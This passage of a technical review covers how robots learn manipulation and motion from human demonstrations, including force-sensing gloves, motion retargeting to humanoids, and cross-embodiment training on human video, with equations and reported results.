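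The operators in this experiment could not feel the contact either. For the hidden plug and the wiping, they watched from the side, a view the policy never received. An operator who cannot feel force can therefore still teach a robot to respond to it, provided the operator can tell the state of the contact in some other way and the robot has a signal that carries the same information. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that if the robot lacks that signal, demonstrations that are consistent given what the operator knows can be inconsistent given the policy's inputs. The operator cannot tell the state of the contact if there is no useful side view, for instance when the socket is at the back of a cupboard.

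The gap is only a rough measure of force. When Xu and colleagues pressed the arm slowly on a scale, the gap grew almost linearly with force, but the stiffness differed by 60% sideways and 81% vertically between two arm poses. The gap also grows when the arm moves fast or lifts something heavy, which can be useful. In one task, the robot had to sort identical-looking objects of 50 and 350 grams, and the operators knew which was which. Of the objects it picked up and placed, a smaller policy sorted 41 of 46 correctly when given both positions and 20 of 36 when given only the reached positions.

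Sorting by weight required a history of nine time steps, because the weight difference was detectable only as the object left the belt. The same history made plug insertion worse, cutting successes from 19 to 12 with visible holes and from 16 to 12 with hidden ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of shortcut de Haan and colleagues described, in which a policy continues the recent movement instead of responding to the plug.

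All of this requires a command to record. When a person works with bare hands or a simple hand-held gripper, the recording contains only the positions the hand or gripper reached. A video of someone pressing a microwave button shows the finger on the button, but not the force, which has to be measured with a sensor. The missing force data is a serious gap in the large collections of human recordings that now train many robots.

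### Letting people use their own hands

One solution is to put the sensor on the person. Adeniji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Force*, made a glove with a magnetic touch sensor under the thumb. The wearer does the task by hand in front of two cameras, feeling everything as usual. From 30 demonstrations per task, a policy learns to predict both the movement of the hand and the force, F̂, that the thumb applied. Software converts the hand's movement into gripper positions. The robot has the same kind of sensor on one of its two fingers, and a controller repeatedly adjusts the gripper's closure, g, according to the measured force, F:

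g ← g + k(F̂ − F)

The gripper closes a little if its force is weaker than the person's and opens a little if it is stronger, and the robot moves on once the two forces nearly match. The constant k sets the size of each adjustment. The robot therefore copies the person's grip force instead of the grip's width, which makes sense because a gripper and a hand can need different widths to hold the same egg equally gently.

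The five tasks were placing bread, an egg and a bag of crisps without crushing them, lifting one plastic cup off a stack, and twisting off a bottle cap. The table shows total successes out of 75. Every policy in it received force readings as input.

| How the robot controls its grip | Trained on glove recordings | Trained on teleoperation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a force and matches it | 58 | 21 |
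| Opens or shuts fully | 11 | 12 |
| Predicts a width | 0 | 11 |

The policies in the lower two rows gained mostly from having force as a target and little from having it as an extra input. In a small test of lifting bread, the policy succeeded 10 times out of 10 even with the force input blanked out. The gap between 58 and 21 fits the idea that a person who feels the egg supplies better forces than a teleoperator who judges the squeeze by eye, but the evidence isn't clean because the two kinds of recording also captured movement differently. The glove measures force only at the thumb, and it combines pressing and sideways forces into one number.

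In *PolyUMI*, Hayes, Krohn and colleagues (2026) put the sensors in a hand-held gripper that the demonstrator uses instead. One of its fingers contains a microphone that picks up vibrations and a camera that films a soft reflective surface. Afterwards, someone moves that finger to the robot's gripper, so the robot gets the same kind of readings as those in the demonstrations. The move takes about ten minutes, and the finger adds about $240 in parts and four hours of assembly.

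The hardest test started with the robot holding a screwdriver horizontally. It had to loosen its grip until the screwdriver swung down to vertical, then tighten before it fell. With the wrist camera, touch and sound, a policy trained on 80 demonstrations succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. The number of successes fell to 7 with touch and sound, 3 with touch alone, 2 with the camera alone and none with sound alone. Hayes and colleagues consider the task particularly hard to teleoperate without touch feedback, so they used a hand-held tool instead. When the robot had to screw in a light bulb, however, the camera-only policy did best, because the camera shows whether the bulb is lit.

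The glove lets the hand move naturally, but software has to account for the difference between a thumb and a gripper. PolyUMI removes most of that difference by having the person work with a gripper, which sacrifices some dexterity and direct skin contact. The choice matters less for using a screwdriver than for a task that needs five fingers. Touch data from people can also supplement robot data. In *SoTa* (2026), adding it improved policies in every condition. The gains came mostly with unfamiliar objects, where touch readings from the robot alone had given mixed results.

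### Touch finer or faster than a person's

Nearly all these experiments address touch that people have but the equipment fails to transmit. Kota and colleagues used bare-finger performance as their standard, and the demonstrators in the glove and tool experiments used their own hands. A sensor that exceeds human touch poses a different problem, because the operator's skin could not feel everything the sensor detects, even through a perfect glove.

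Some touch sensors already detect finer detail than a human fingertip. The gel pad in Kota and colleagues' rig produces about 16 pixels per millimetre, while a fingertip can distinguish two points only if they are roughly 2 millimetres apart. The display was even coarser than a fingertip, and neither task needed finer detail. A direct test would make the right action depend on something a bare finger misses, such as a scratch a tenth of a millimetre wide. Magnification might help the operator, much as the coarse display enlarged the buttons for some participants.

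PolyUMI's microphone captures vibrations up to 8,000 hertz, while skin feels them only up to roughly 1,000. Demonstrators could listen to the contact through headphones, and Hayes and colleagues report that this made their demonstrations more consistent, though they give no figures. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to teaching with touch beyond what human skin can feel, and it works because people can hear the frequencies the microphone captures. *TacO* (2026) records contact vibrations 44,100 times a second, enough to capture frequencies up to about 22,000 hertz, which is above what most adults can hear.

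A sensor's speed is harder to display to the operator. Shan and colleagues describe sensors that report rapid changes as they happen and can detect slipping with little delay. Suppose one detects a slip within 5 milliseconds, while a person takes about 100 to tighten their grip. An object in free fall drops 0.1 millimetres in 5 milliseconds and 5 centimetres in 100. Every demonstration would include the operator's late reaction, and a robot trained to copy the demonstrations faithfully would reproduce it. Slowing the display down doesn't help, because the object keeps falling.

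A better approach is for the person to demonstrate the target force and for a controller to make the fast corrections. Adeniji and colleagues' system already divides the work this way, though they did not test it on reactions faster than a person's. Shan and colleagues describe recent systems with a similar split, in which a slower policy plans the movement and a faster layer adjusts it by touch. An evaluator watching on video would still not see a slip or the force that stopped it.

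## Copying human motion onto robot bodies and hands

Retargeting converts a recording of a person's movement into joint angles for a robot by finding, for each moment of the recording, a pose the robot's body can take. It is the usual practical solution to the correspondence problem. The main difficulty is deciding what the robot's pose should have in common with the person's.

### A two-link arm

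Suppose a person reaches for a cup on a shelf. Their upper arm is level and 0.30 metres long, and their forearm points straight up and is 0.25 metres long, so their hand is 0.30 metres in front of the shoulder and 0.25 metres above it. If a robot arm with two 0.40-metre links copies the person's joint angles, its hand ends up 0.40 metres forward and 0.40 metres up, and misses the cup by √(0.10² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.18 metres.

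Inverse kinematics works backwards from where the hand should be to the joint angles that put it there. The squared distance from the shoulder to the cup is r² = 0.30² + 0.25² = 0.1525. For links of length l₁ and l₂ and an elbow bent by θ from straight,

r² = l₁² + l₂² + 2 l₁ l₂ cos θ

With both links at 0.40 metres, cos θ = (0.1525 − 0.32)/0.32 ≈ −0.523, so the elbow must bend about 122 degrees. The upper arm must also tilt 21 degrees below level, which leaves the robot's elbow 16 centimetres from where the person's was.

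An engineer can instead scale the person's reach by the ratio of the arm lengths, 0.80/0.55 ≈ 1.45. The robot can then reach the scaled target with its elbow at about 90 degrees and its upper arm nearly level. The posture looks right, but the hand is again 18 centimetres from the cup. Scaling therefore suits a wave but not reaching for the cup, which needs the unscaled target, so the engineer has to choose between them before any software runs.

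### From a recording to a robot that moves

*Adapt Human Motion for Robots with NVIDIA SOMA Retargeter* (NVIDIA, November 2026) describes a complete pipeline of this kind. The recording might show someone stepping forward and then reaching for the cup.

The recording can come from a motion-capture session, a single video or a model that generates movement from text. These sources use different skeletons and file formats, so the next step is to fit the motion to a common skeleton. *SOMA* (Saito, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one skeleton to drive five models of the human body. The retargeter reads a file of that skeleton's movements.

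Scaling comes next. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, give the formula for their own method, General Motion Retargeting (GMR). The target for body part b is

p̂_b = (h/h_ref) [s_b (p_b − p_root) + s_root p_root]

Here p_b is the part's position in the recording, p_root is the pelvis's position, h is the person's height and h_ref is a reference height. Each part has its own scale factor, s_b, so the legs can shrink more than the arms.

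They found that scaling caused most of the faults in earlier methods, and the formula shows how it can make a planted foot slide. While the person's foot is planted, p_b stays constant and the pelvis moves over it. If the foot's factor is 0.8, the pelvis's is 0.7 and the heights are equal, moving the pelvis forward by half a metre moves the foot's target by (0.7 − 0.8) × 0.5 metres. The robot's foot therefore slides back 5 centimetres when it should stay still.

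Inverse kinematics then finds the robot's joint angles, q, for each frame t. The compact version in Liu, Shin and colleagues' *ImMimic* (2025), with a weight added for each keypoint, is

minimise over qₜ: Σᵢ wᵢ ‖p̂ᵢ,ₜ − fᵢ(qₜ)‖² + β ‖qₜ − qₜ₋₁‖²
subject to q_min ≤ qₜ ≤ q_max

- **Keypoint error.** p̂ᵢ,ₜ is the scaled target for keypoint i, such as the left hand, and fᵢ(qₜ) is where the robot's matching part would be with joint angles qₜ. Many methods add a similar term for the direction each part faces.
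- **Weights.** The weight wᵢ sets how much an error at each keypoint matters. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Motion Retargeting*, a guide to using a different solver with the retargeter, recommends high weights for the feet and pelvis, to maintain balance, and low ones for the shoulders, because the elbow and wrist targets already constrain the arm.
- **Smoothness.** The second term penalises changes from the previous frame. If a single joint with weight 1 has a target that jumps by 10 degrees and β is 0.25, the joint moves 8 degrees in the first frame and 9.6 by the second. A larger β removes more jitter but makes the robot lag.
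- **Limits.** q_min and q_max are the ends of each joint's range.

For the first frame, the solver in NVIDIA's guide tries 64 random starting poses. After that, it starts each frame from the previous solution and limits how fast the joints can move, so the robot does not jump to a distant pose that fits slightly better.

The retargeter then applies corrections, including one that holds planted feet still. For every frame, it saves the position and orientation of the robot's root and all its joint angles to a file. The file records the movement but no forces, so a robot that simply played it back might fall over.

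The final step is to train a tracking policy in simulation by reinforcement learning. The policy receives the robot's proprioception and the reference motion, and is rewarded for staying close to it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, used only five reward terms: following the body's motion, following the object's motion, and avoiding jerky commands, joint limits and self-collisions. They also pushed the simulated robot at random and varied its centre of mass, so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real robot.

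### Sliding feet, sunken hands and lost contacts

Reinforcement learning can repair some retargeting mistakes, since a simulated foot can't pass through a simulated floor even if the reference motion puts it there. Araújo and colleagues tested how well this works. They retargeted 21 human movements to the Unitree G1, a small humanoid, using GMR and two earlier open methods, PHC and ProtoMotions. They also included versions of the same movements supplied by Unitree, and used the same training method for every version.

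For 14 of the 21 movements, every version produced a policy that succeeded at least 98% of the time in the main tests. The worst failures on the others had visible causes. PHC's versions of two long dances sank into the floor, by 60 centimetres in one case, and the policies almost never finished them. In ProtoMotions' version of a stop-and-go run, the legs passed through each other, and the policy succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 98% for GMR's version. In GMR's version of another dance, the waist angle jumped suddenly, and success fell to 51% in a second simulator.

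In one turning movement, the failures came from the starting pose rather than the retargeter. The policy trained on Unitree's version succeeded 47% of the time when the reference started at the first frame and 100% when it started 49 frames later, from a pose the robot could reach safely.

None of these movements involved handling objects, which is where the optimiser's usual targets are weakest. A target for the hand specifies a point in space and ignores the box next to it. Yang and colleagues instead join points on the body, the object and the ground into a mesh, and preserve each point's position relative to its neighbours:

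L(pᵢ) = pᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ

The sum is the average position of the neighbouring points. OmniRetarget minimises the change in L between the human's mesh and the robot's, so a hand resting on a box should stay close to the same part of the box. It also imposes hard constraints, which the optimiser can't break to get a better fit: bodies must not overlap, joints must stay within their position and speed limits, and a planted foot must not move.

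They compared it with PHC, GMR and VideoMimic, which discourages collisions with a penalty instead of forbidding them. The table shows averages for box-moving tasks.

| Method | Time with overlapping bodies | Deepest overlap | Planted time with feet sliding | Hand contact kept | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHC | 68% | 5.1 cm | 5% | 96% | 71% |
| GMR | 83% | 8.5 cm | 2% | 99% | 51% |
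| VideoMimic | 60% | 7.5 cm | 12% | 77% | 4% |
| OmniRetarget | 0% | 1.3 cm | 0% | 96% | 82% |

GMR kept the most contact partly because its hands were often inside the box. On terrain tasks such as climbing a platform, GMR kept contact for 67% of the required time and its policies succeeded 79% of the time, while PHC kept contact for 45% and its policies succeeded 53% of the time. GMR's overlap on these tasks lasted longer than PHC's but was shallower, so the comparison on overlap is less clear. On movements without objects, policies trained on Unitree's data and on OmniRetarget's both succeeded every time, even though Unitree's data had some sliding and overlap.

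*Unified Motion Retargeting for Humanoids with Learned Point Cloud Correspondence* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) matches points spread over the whole surface of the body instead of a few joints. Replacing OmniRetarget's reference motions with those from this method, and changing nothing else, raised policy success from 83% to 99% for carrying an object and from 11% to 44% for stairs. Success at pushing barely changed, and success on a chair task fell from 80% to 75%.

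Cao and colleagues suggest that OmniRetarget's rule for planted feet may have hurt its performance on the terrain tasks. The rule applies a hard constraint to any foot moving slower than 1 centimetre per second, which helps only if that threshold correctly identifies planted feet. The terrain motions came from generated videos, which are noisier than motion capture, so the threshold may have misidentified some feet.

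The same study found that better retargeting hardly mattered when a large policy also received the original human motion during training. Without the human motion, the new references gave results about 10% better than the existing ones.

Other 2026 results agree, though the gains vary widely. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* reports success rates only competitive with those of GMR and ProtoMotions. *Make Tracking Easy* traces a distorted arm movement to a shoulder joint that GMR left stuck near its limit, and finds that policies trained on cleaner motion earned higher rewards. The largest gap is for robot hands. In *TopoRetarget*, policies trained with the paper's method to spin a pen succeeded 87.5% of the time, over 40 percentage points above those trained with any rival method.

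Nearly all these figures measure whether the robot followed the reference, not whether it did what the person did. The test can also be lenient. In *ReActor* (2026), a trial fails only if the robot's root strays more than a metre or 45 degrees from its target, so a robot could pass with its hands in the wrong place. In the pushing task, both sets of policies moved the object almost every time, but average joint error was 0.63 radians with the new references and 1.04 with OmniRetarget's.

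Araújo and colleagues therefore also asked 20 people which retargeted clips looked more like the original. The participants preferred GMR's clips to those from the other open methods, and Unitree's clips to GMR's. People are good judges of this because the original is a human movement.

### Why a gripper cannot copy a grasp

A robot hand with several fingers can at least imitate the shape of a human grasp. A two-finger gripper has no counterpart for most of the fingers, so there are few matching points from which to calculate the keypoint error. *Imitating What Works* (Zhai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds that a grasp must suit the movement that follows it. For example, a firm underhand grip on a door handle is stable, but it makes turning the handle clockwise with the right hand very awkward.

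Human motion does not always transfer easily to a robot hand that resembles a human one, either. *ImMimic* tested two grippers and two multi-fingered hands on the same arm and found that the hands did not always move more like the demonstrator than the grippers did, partly because of how the hands were mounted. When policies learned hammering from 100 human videos and five robot demonstrations, without *ImMimic*'s extra alignment step, one of the two-finger grippers succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and neither hand succeeded at all.

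Zhai and colleagues take the movement from a video of a person and work out the grasp in simulation. They track the object's position and orientation in the video, then test that path with different candidate grasps on a simulated robot. If every grasp fails, they discard the path. Otherwise, they use the successes and failures as labels to train a model that scores grasps. On the real robot, a separate program proposes stable grasps and the model picks one that suits the task.

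The simulation treats the object as rigidly attached to the gripper once it is grasped, so it checks whether the arm can complete the movement but not whether the object would slip.

### Retargeting the object's motion

Once the object's path is known, the hand's path is no longer needed. If T_object(t) is the object's pose at time t and G is the gripper's pose relative to the object, the gripper has to follow

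T_gripper(t) = T_object(t) G

G stays constant as long as the grip holds. Each robot can have its own G while the object's path stays the same.

*Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body* (Kallakuri, 2026) describes a system that has robots reproduce the motion of the object a person handled, rather than the motion of the person's hand. Kallakuri, founder of the company Dxtr AI, argues that a scaled hand path is only a guess about what a different body should do, whereas any robot either reproduces the object's motion or doesn't. A person does the task while wearing a phone. Software extracts the object's path, a 3D model of it and the times the person held it, then tries to reproduce the path with each simulated robot. A robot passes if the object stays within 50 millimetres and 15 degrees of the recorded path for at least 85% of the scored frames, and the motion also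 meets limits on quality and collisions.

The test covered 42 recordings and eight robots, though not every combination. Of 157 attempts, 31.2% passed and 52.2% failed. The system refused 14.0% before moving, for reasons such as an object too wide for the gripper, and 2.5% could not be judged because stored data was missing. The pass rate was 33% when the system ranked grasps by how much of the path the arm could complete, compared with 13% when it ranked them by grasp quality alone.

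The refusals looked sound, because all 13 refused attempts that the system ran anyway failed. However, five of those involved a robot whose public model has its hand fixed in place, so those five failures are weak evidence about the other refusals. A robot's specifications barely helped to predict which demonstrations it could use, so simulating the demonstrations seems necessary.

The method handles only rigid objects, and nobody has yet trained a policy on its output. A pass also doesn't show that the grip would hold on a real robot.

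In *Human2Any*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of approach on real robots. Their system learns from human videos how one object moves relative to another, such as a cup tilting over a bowl, and learns each robot's grasps separately in simulation. At run time it combines the two and checks for collisions and unreachable poses. In unfamiliar simulated scenes, using these checks to guide the search for a plan, rather than to reject finished plans, raised success from 52% to 80% for pouring and from 40% to 60% for hanging a mug.

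### Discounting movements the robot cannot make

Simulation filters accept or reject a whole path. A gentler approach gives less weight to the parts of a demonstration that the robot can't perform.

Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, train two models on the robot's own movements. One guesses the command that would take the gripper from one demonstrated pose to the next, and the other predicts where that command would really take it. For each component d of the pose, the score depends on the gap between the predicted and demonstrated values:

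f_d = exp(−|p̃_d − p_d| / σ)

If σ is 1 centimetre, a movement the robot can reproduce exactly scores 1, and one it would miss by a centimetre scores 0.37. The average score over the six components of position and orientation determines how the demonstration is used in training.

The demonstrator also gets feedback on whether the robot could perform the motion. They hold a tool shaped like the robot's gripper, which vibrates when they exceed the robot's speed or pose limits, and a coloured display shows afterwards which parts of the motion were infeasible. In tests with 15 people on two tasks, policies trained with this feedback performed more than 3.2 times as well as those trained without it. People can evidently learn to move within a robot's limits when they get feedback on them.

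Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, don't need a model of the robot's dynamics. As the robot practises, a neural network learns to reconstruct the movements it has made. The network reconstructs unfamiliar movements badly, so its error e on a demonstrated movement indicates how far that movement is from anything the robot has done. The weight is

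f = (τ_high − e)/(τ_high − τ_low), limited to between 0 and 1

Movements with an error below τ_low count fully and those above τ_high not at all.

In a simple simulation, a point had to travel 8 metres without exceeding a speed limit. Half of the 20 demonstrations were too fast. Ordinary imitation succeeded 15% of the time, and the weighted version succeeded 90% of the time. When the demonstrations covered five routes, of which only two were feasible, ordinary imitation succeeded 50% of the time and the weighted version 100%.

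The method's weakness is that its network can't distinguish movements the robot hasn't tried from movements it can't make. The method raises its thresholds as training goes on to let in more of the demonstrations, but a movement the robot is capable of could stay excluded if the robot never happens to try it.

### Building the robot to fit the person

*Human-as-Humanoid* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the embodiment gap through hardware design. The robot, PrimeU, is an upper body with 60 degrees of freedom, 40 of them in its hands. Its reach is 1.02 times that of an average man, its shoulders are 0.97 times as wide and its hands are the same length. The software solves for the fingers first, then the arms, and finally the neck and waist, because solving for all 60 joints together is unreliable.

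Recording people this way produced demonstrations 4.8 to 7.2 times as fast as teleoperating the robot. The real robot could pour water, pack a bag, twist a cap and place a ring using policies fine-tuned only on the converted recordings, without any robot demonstrations of those tasks.

Lin and colleagues note that human demonstrations need substantial adaptation if the robot's reach, viewpoint or hands differ strongly from a person's. Their pipeline also needs at least one outside camera synchronised with the head camera, because the hands are often hidden from a single view. This requirement rules out most existing first-person video.

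The converted labels have another limit: like the reached positions in the microwave-button test, they don't specify how hard to press.

A robot built to human proportions, like PrimeU, makes human data easy to use but lacks much of the advantage that a different body could have offered.

### Joints and ranges that people lack

All these methods reduce a human movement to what the robot can do. Because of the optimiser's objective, none adds movements that the robot can make but the person can't.

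Suppose the robot's wrist can spin without limit by an angle φ, and no target depends on that angle. The keypoint error is then the same whatever φ is. All that remains of the objective is

β (φₜ − φₜ₋₁)²

This is smallest when φ doesn't change, so the wrist stays at its starting angle for the whole recording. Many solvers, including Lin and colleagues', can also pull joints towards a preset pose with a term such as λ(φₜ − φ₀)², in which case the wrist settles at φ₀. The demonstrator controls neither outcome, because the engineer chose the starting pose, the preset angle and the penalties. A policy trained on such recordings would learn to keep the wrist still.

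Extra range in a familiar joint raises the same problem. If the robot arm's elbow can bend both ways, the arm can also reach the cup with its upper arm pointing almost straight up and its elbow bent 122 degrees backwards. Both poses put the hand in exactly the right position. But the backwards elbow is 54 centimetres from where the person's elbow was, compared with 16 for the ordinary pose, so any weight on the elbow target rules out the backwards pose. With no such weight, the choice depends on the previous frame or the initial guess. The backwards pose would be better if a lamp stood where the forward elbow has to go, but nothing in the recording could show that.

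Araújo and colleagues report that they sometimes had to narrow a robot's joint limits "to avoid nonhuman movements". This makes sense when the robot is meant to look human, but it would remove much of the advantage of a humanoid such as Atlas, whose joints can turn without limit.

The tracking policy is unlikely to recover what the retargeter left out, because it earns reward for staying close to the reference and training attempts end early when it strays too far. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when teaching a robot to flip off a wall. A human foot bends to grip the wall, but the robot's rigid foot has to meet it at a flatter angle. The solution depended on the engineers knowing which part of the demonstration to ignore. They stopped rewarding the policy for matching the foot's orientation and doubled the permitted position error for the hands and feet to half a metre. The real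 robot then succeeded in all five attempts.

Retargeting the object's motion instead of the person's gives the robot more freedom. A robot following the path of a jar lid could keep hold of it and turn its wrist through a full 360 degrees, where the person needed four turns. It would still have to pause whenever the person let go to regrip, because the recorded path includes the pauses. Kallakuri acknowledges this drawback, noting that a robot that finds a better path than the person's counts as having missed the target.

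## One policy trained on many robots and on human video

Retargeting converts each human movement into a robot movement before training starts. Cross-embodiment training instead uses recordings from several bodies, and the model has to learn mostly on its own how their movements correspond. If this works, a new robot needs little data of its own, and people can teach it by doing their usual work while wearing head-mounted cameras.

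The first large test was Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 project that pooled data from 22 robots and used it to train a family of models called RT-X. Pooling helped most when a laboratory had little data. When a laboratory had plenty, the smaller RT-X model did no better than a model trained only on data from that laboratory's robot, but a much larger RT-X model did. CrossFormer (2024) extended the idea from arms to wheeled robots, walking robots and quadcopters, using a shared network with separate output layers for different kinds of action. It performed about as well as policies trained for one robot at a time. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for robot arms as mixed, because pooled data often added little to the target robot's own data.

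### A person as one more robot

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, asked whether a policy trained on many robots could also learn from people, treating a person as another body. The work was done at the robotics company Physical Intelligence and started from its π0.5 model. The team made recordings of people resemble robot recordings as closely as it could, and added no special method for aligning people with robots.

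People wore a head camera and a small camera on each wrist, to match the robot's wrist cameras. They repeated each task many times, as a teleoperator would, and kept their hands in view. This produced 14 hours of recordings across four tasks. Software then reconstructed the head camera's movement and the 3D positions of 17 keypoints on each hand. The keypoints on the palm, middle finger and ring finger define the hand's position and orientation, which the model treats like a gripper's pose.

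The actions are future poses relative to the current one. If T₀ is the pose now and Tᵢ is the pose i steps later, the action for step i is

aᵢ = T₀⁻¹ Tᵢ

A human hand and a robot gripper that both move 10 centimetres forward and tilt by 30 degrees therefore produce the same numbers, wherever they start. The person's head movement stands in for the movement of the robot's wheeled base.

Annotators also labelled the recordings with subtasks, such as picking up a spice bottle. The model learns to predict the current subtask from the images and the overall instruction, and then predict the movement that carries it out.

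The team left gripper actions out of the human data because it is hard to estimate from video how far open a hand is while it handles something. The model therefore had to learn when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone.

In the final round of training, half the data came from people doing the new task and half from robots doing the most similar task available.

### What 14 hours of recordings added

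In each test, the human recordings contained something the robot data lacked. The table's first two rows show success rates, and the last two show the share of objects or eggs the robot put in the right place.

| Task | Covered by robot data | Covered only by human data | Without human data | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | Other homes | The test home | 32% | 71% |
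| Tidying a dresser | Other homes | The test home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Rubbish and dinnerware | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

Egg sorting is the clearest case. A robot that ignores colour and chooses between two cartons should get about half the eggs right, which is close to what the robot-only policy did. The robot could already pick up an egg and put it down, and the recordings taught it which carton to use. In the other tasks, people also supplied a place, an object or a rule that they can perceive as well as the robot can, and no task needed a movement that people can't make.

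The recordings supplied more than rules. On the spice and dresser tasks, Kareer and colleagues got the best results when both halves of the system, the subtask predictor and the half that generates movements, were trained on the human data. When only the subtask predictor had the data, the movement half followed commands incorrectly. For example, when the command was to pick up a spice bottle, it reached for bottles that were already on the tray. When only the movement half had the data, the subtask predictor kept issuing the command to pick up a bottle long after the robot had done so.

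The benefit of the human recordings also depended heavily on the model's pretraining. The team repeated the experiment with models pretrained on different fractions of the company's range of scenes and tasks. The human recordings did not help models with no robot pretraining or a quarter of the full range, but clearly helped those with three quarters or all of it. Adding data from other kinds of robot increased the gains further. In the egg-sorting task, wider robot pretraining barely helped by itself, since no robot recording showed sorting, but it made the human recordings far more useful.

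Kareer and colleagues suggest that pretraining on more varied data leads the model to represent people and robots in the same way. When they plotted the model's internal representations, the human and robot points overlapped more as the pretraining data became more varied. However, reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances. The more varied datasets were presumably also larger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

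For the eggs and the dresser, human recordings worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the target robot. For clearing the table, they worked much less well. The team also recorded 7.45 hours of table clearing on a UR5, an industrial arm, and used it to train the policy for a different arm. This data also helped, but less than the target robot's own data would have. On this task, human recordings were therefore useful in much the same way as data from another type of robot.

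### A hundred times as much human video

Fourteen hours is a small fraction of what is now available. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports that in November 2026 NVIDIA released 100,000 of the million hours in its Human-1M dataset. The release consists of first-person video with head tracking, hand tracking and written descriptions. O’Shei expects it to help more with testing cross-embodiment policies than another round of simulated data would, but notes that video of hands doesn't record joint torques, touch or the limits of any particular robot's motors.

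Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, measured the effect of training on more human video. They trained a VLA and a world-action model, which predicts future video along with actions, keeping the robot data fixed and increasing the human data from 1% to 100% of a pool of about 1,850 hours. Both models predicted the pose of each wrist and of all five fingertips, so the team could measure the error for each part of the hand on held-out robot recordings.

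The error in wrist position fell steadily. On the real robot's recordings, it dropped by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the world-action model. The errors in wrist rotation and fingertip pose showed no consistent decline, even though the robot had hands with fingers. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the causes are the difference between human and robot hands and mistakes in tracking human fingers. Better tracking would fix only the tracking mistakes.

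Increasing the data a hundredfold reduced the error by only 20%, or about a tenth of the starting error for each tenfold increase. If the VLA's trend continued from 1,850 hours to the 100,000 in NVIDIA's release, the error in wrist position would fall by another 22% or so. This is a rough extrapolation from a single study, and it doesn't cover fingers.

Success in simulated kitchens rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model. With 240 trials for each policy, two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in five, so neither rise is convincing alone. But both models improved, and their errors also fell, so a small real effect is more likely than not.

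How closely the recordings match the robot may matter more than how many there are. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey, cites a result from a model called Liber-0, in which 10,000 hours of data from people wearing gloves worked better than 2 million hours of web video when later training was identical. A more human-like robot also gained more from the same human data. In another study the survey cites, a 5:1 ratio of human to robot data gave worse results than a 2:1 ratio.

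### What a shared action space leaves out

The improvement was in the wrist's position, the part of a movement that people and robots share most fully. This fits a general argument that a shared action space, the common format in which a model predicts actions for every body, can transfer only what the bodies have in common. A robot must therefore learn any ability that only it has from its own data or through reinforcement learning.

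The missing gripper actions show how this happens. When a recording lacks some component of the action, training can leave that component out of the loss. In simplified form,

L = Σⱼ mⱼ (aⱼ − π_θ(o)ⱼ)² / Σⱼ mⱼ

where mⱼ is 1 if the recording contains component j and 0 if it doesn't. For the gripper, m is 0 in every human example, so the human data never directly corrects the model's prediction of when to close it. A component that only one robot possesses, such as an extra joint, has m = 0 for every other body. However many hours the others contribute, the only direct lessons about that joint come from the one robot that has it.

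Adding a missing component to the shared actions helps when people have a counterpart to it. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a measure of how far the hand had closed. They also trained models on human video to predict what an action would do and how close the robot was to success. When the robot failed, they used these models to propose and rank corrections, which became training data. Success across seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81%. Much of the benefit came from the robot's own failures, which human recordings could not have contained.

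Other abilities are lost because a hand's pose doesn't describe them. If the policy outputs only the gripper's pose, inverse kinematics determines the elbow's posture, so the policy can't learn when bending the elbow backwards would be better. In *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) make the general point that specifying the hand's motion isn't enough when a task needs whole-body coordination or a particular dynamic response.

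The same problem arises with force. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) note in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that the same commanded displacement can produce different physical behaviour on two robots. A command that makes one arm press the microwave button with 8 newtons would make an arm five times as stiff press it with up to 40.

A wrist that turns without limit is a more awkward case for the argument. A single target pose can't specify a full turn, because the gripper's orientation is the same before and after it. But a sequence of poses can, by stepping through 30 degrees, 60 degrees and so on, so the shared format can express the movement that takes a jar lid off in one go. The bottleneck is the recordings, which contain no example of this movement because no human wrist can turn that way.

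### A shirt, and a robot with no folding data

One result seems to contradict the argument. *π0.7* (2026) describes a later Physical Intelligence model, trained on data from many robots, human video and earlier models' attempts. Most of its laundry-folding data came from a pair of small, light arms. The team then had the model fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, for which nobody had collected laundry data. These arms are much longer and heavier, and stand at the sides of the table.

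The robot folded the shirt in 80% of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried the task on the UR5e arms. They would presumably have improved with practice, but the match is still impressive.

The robot's method is more relevant here. On the small arms, operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting. On the large arms, the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better. In another task, operators of the small robot held a bag open with one arm and put a shirt in with the other. A single UR5e arm, which has a longer reach, picked the shirt up and placed it in the bag. No one had shown the robot how to do either task that way.

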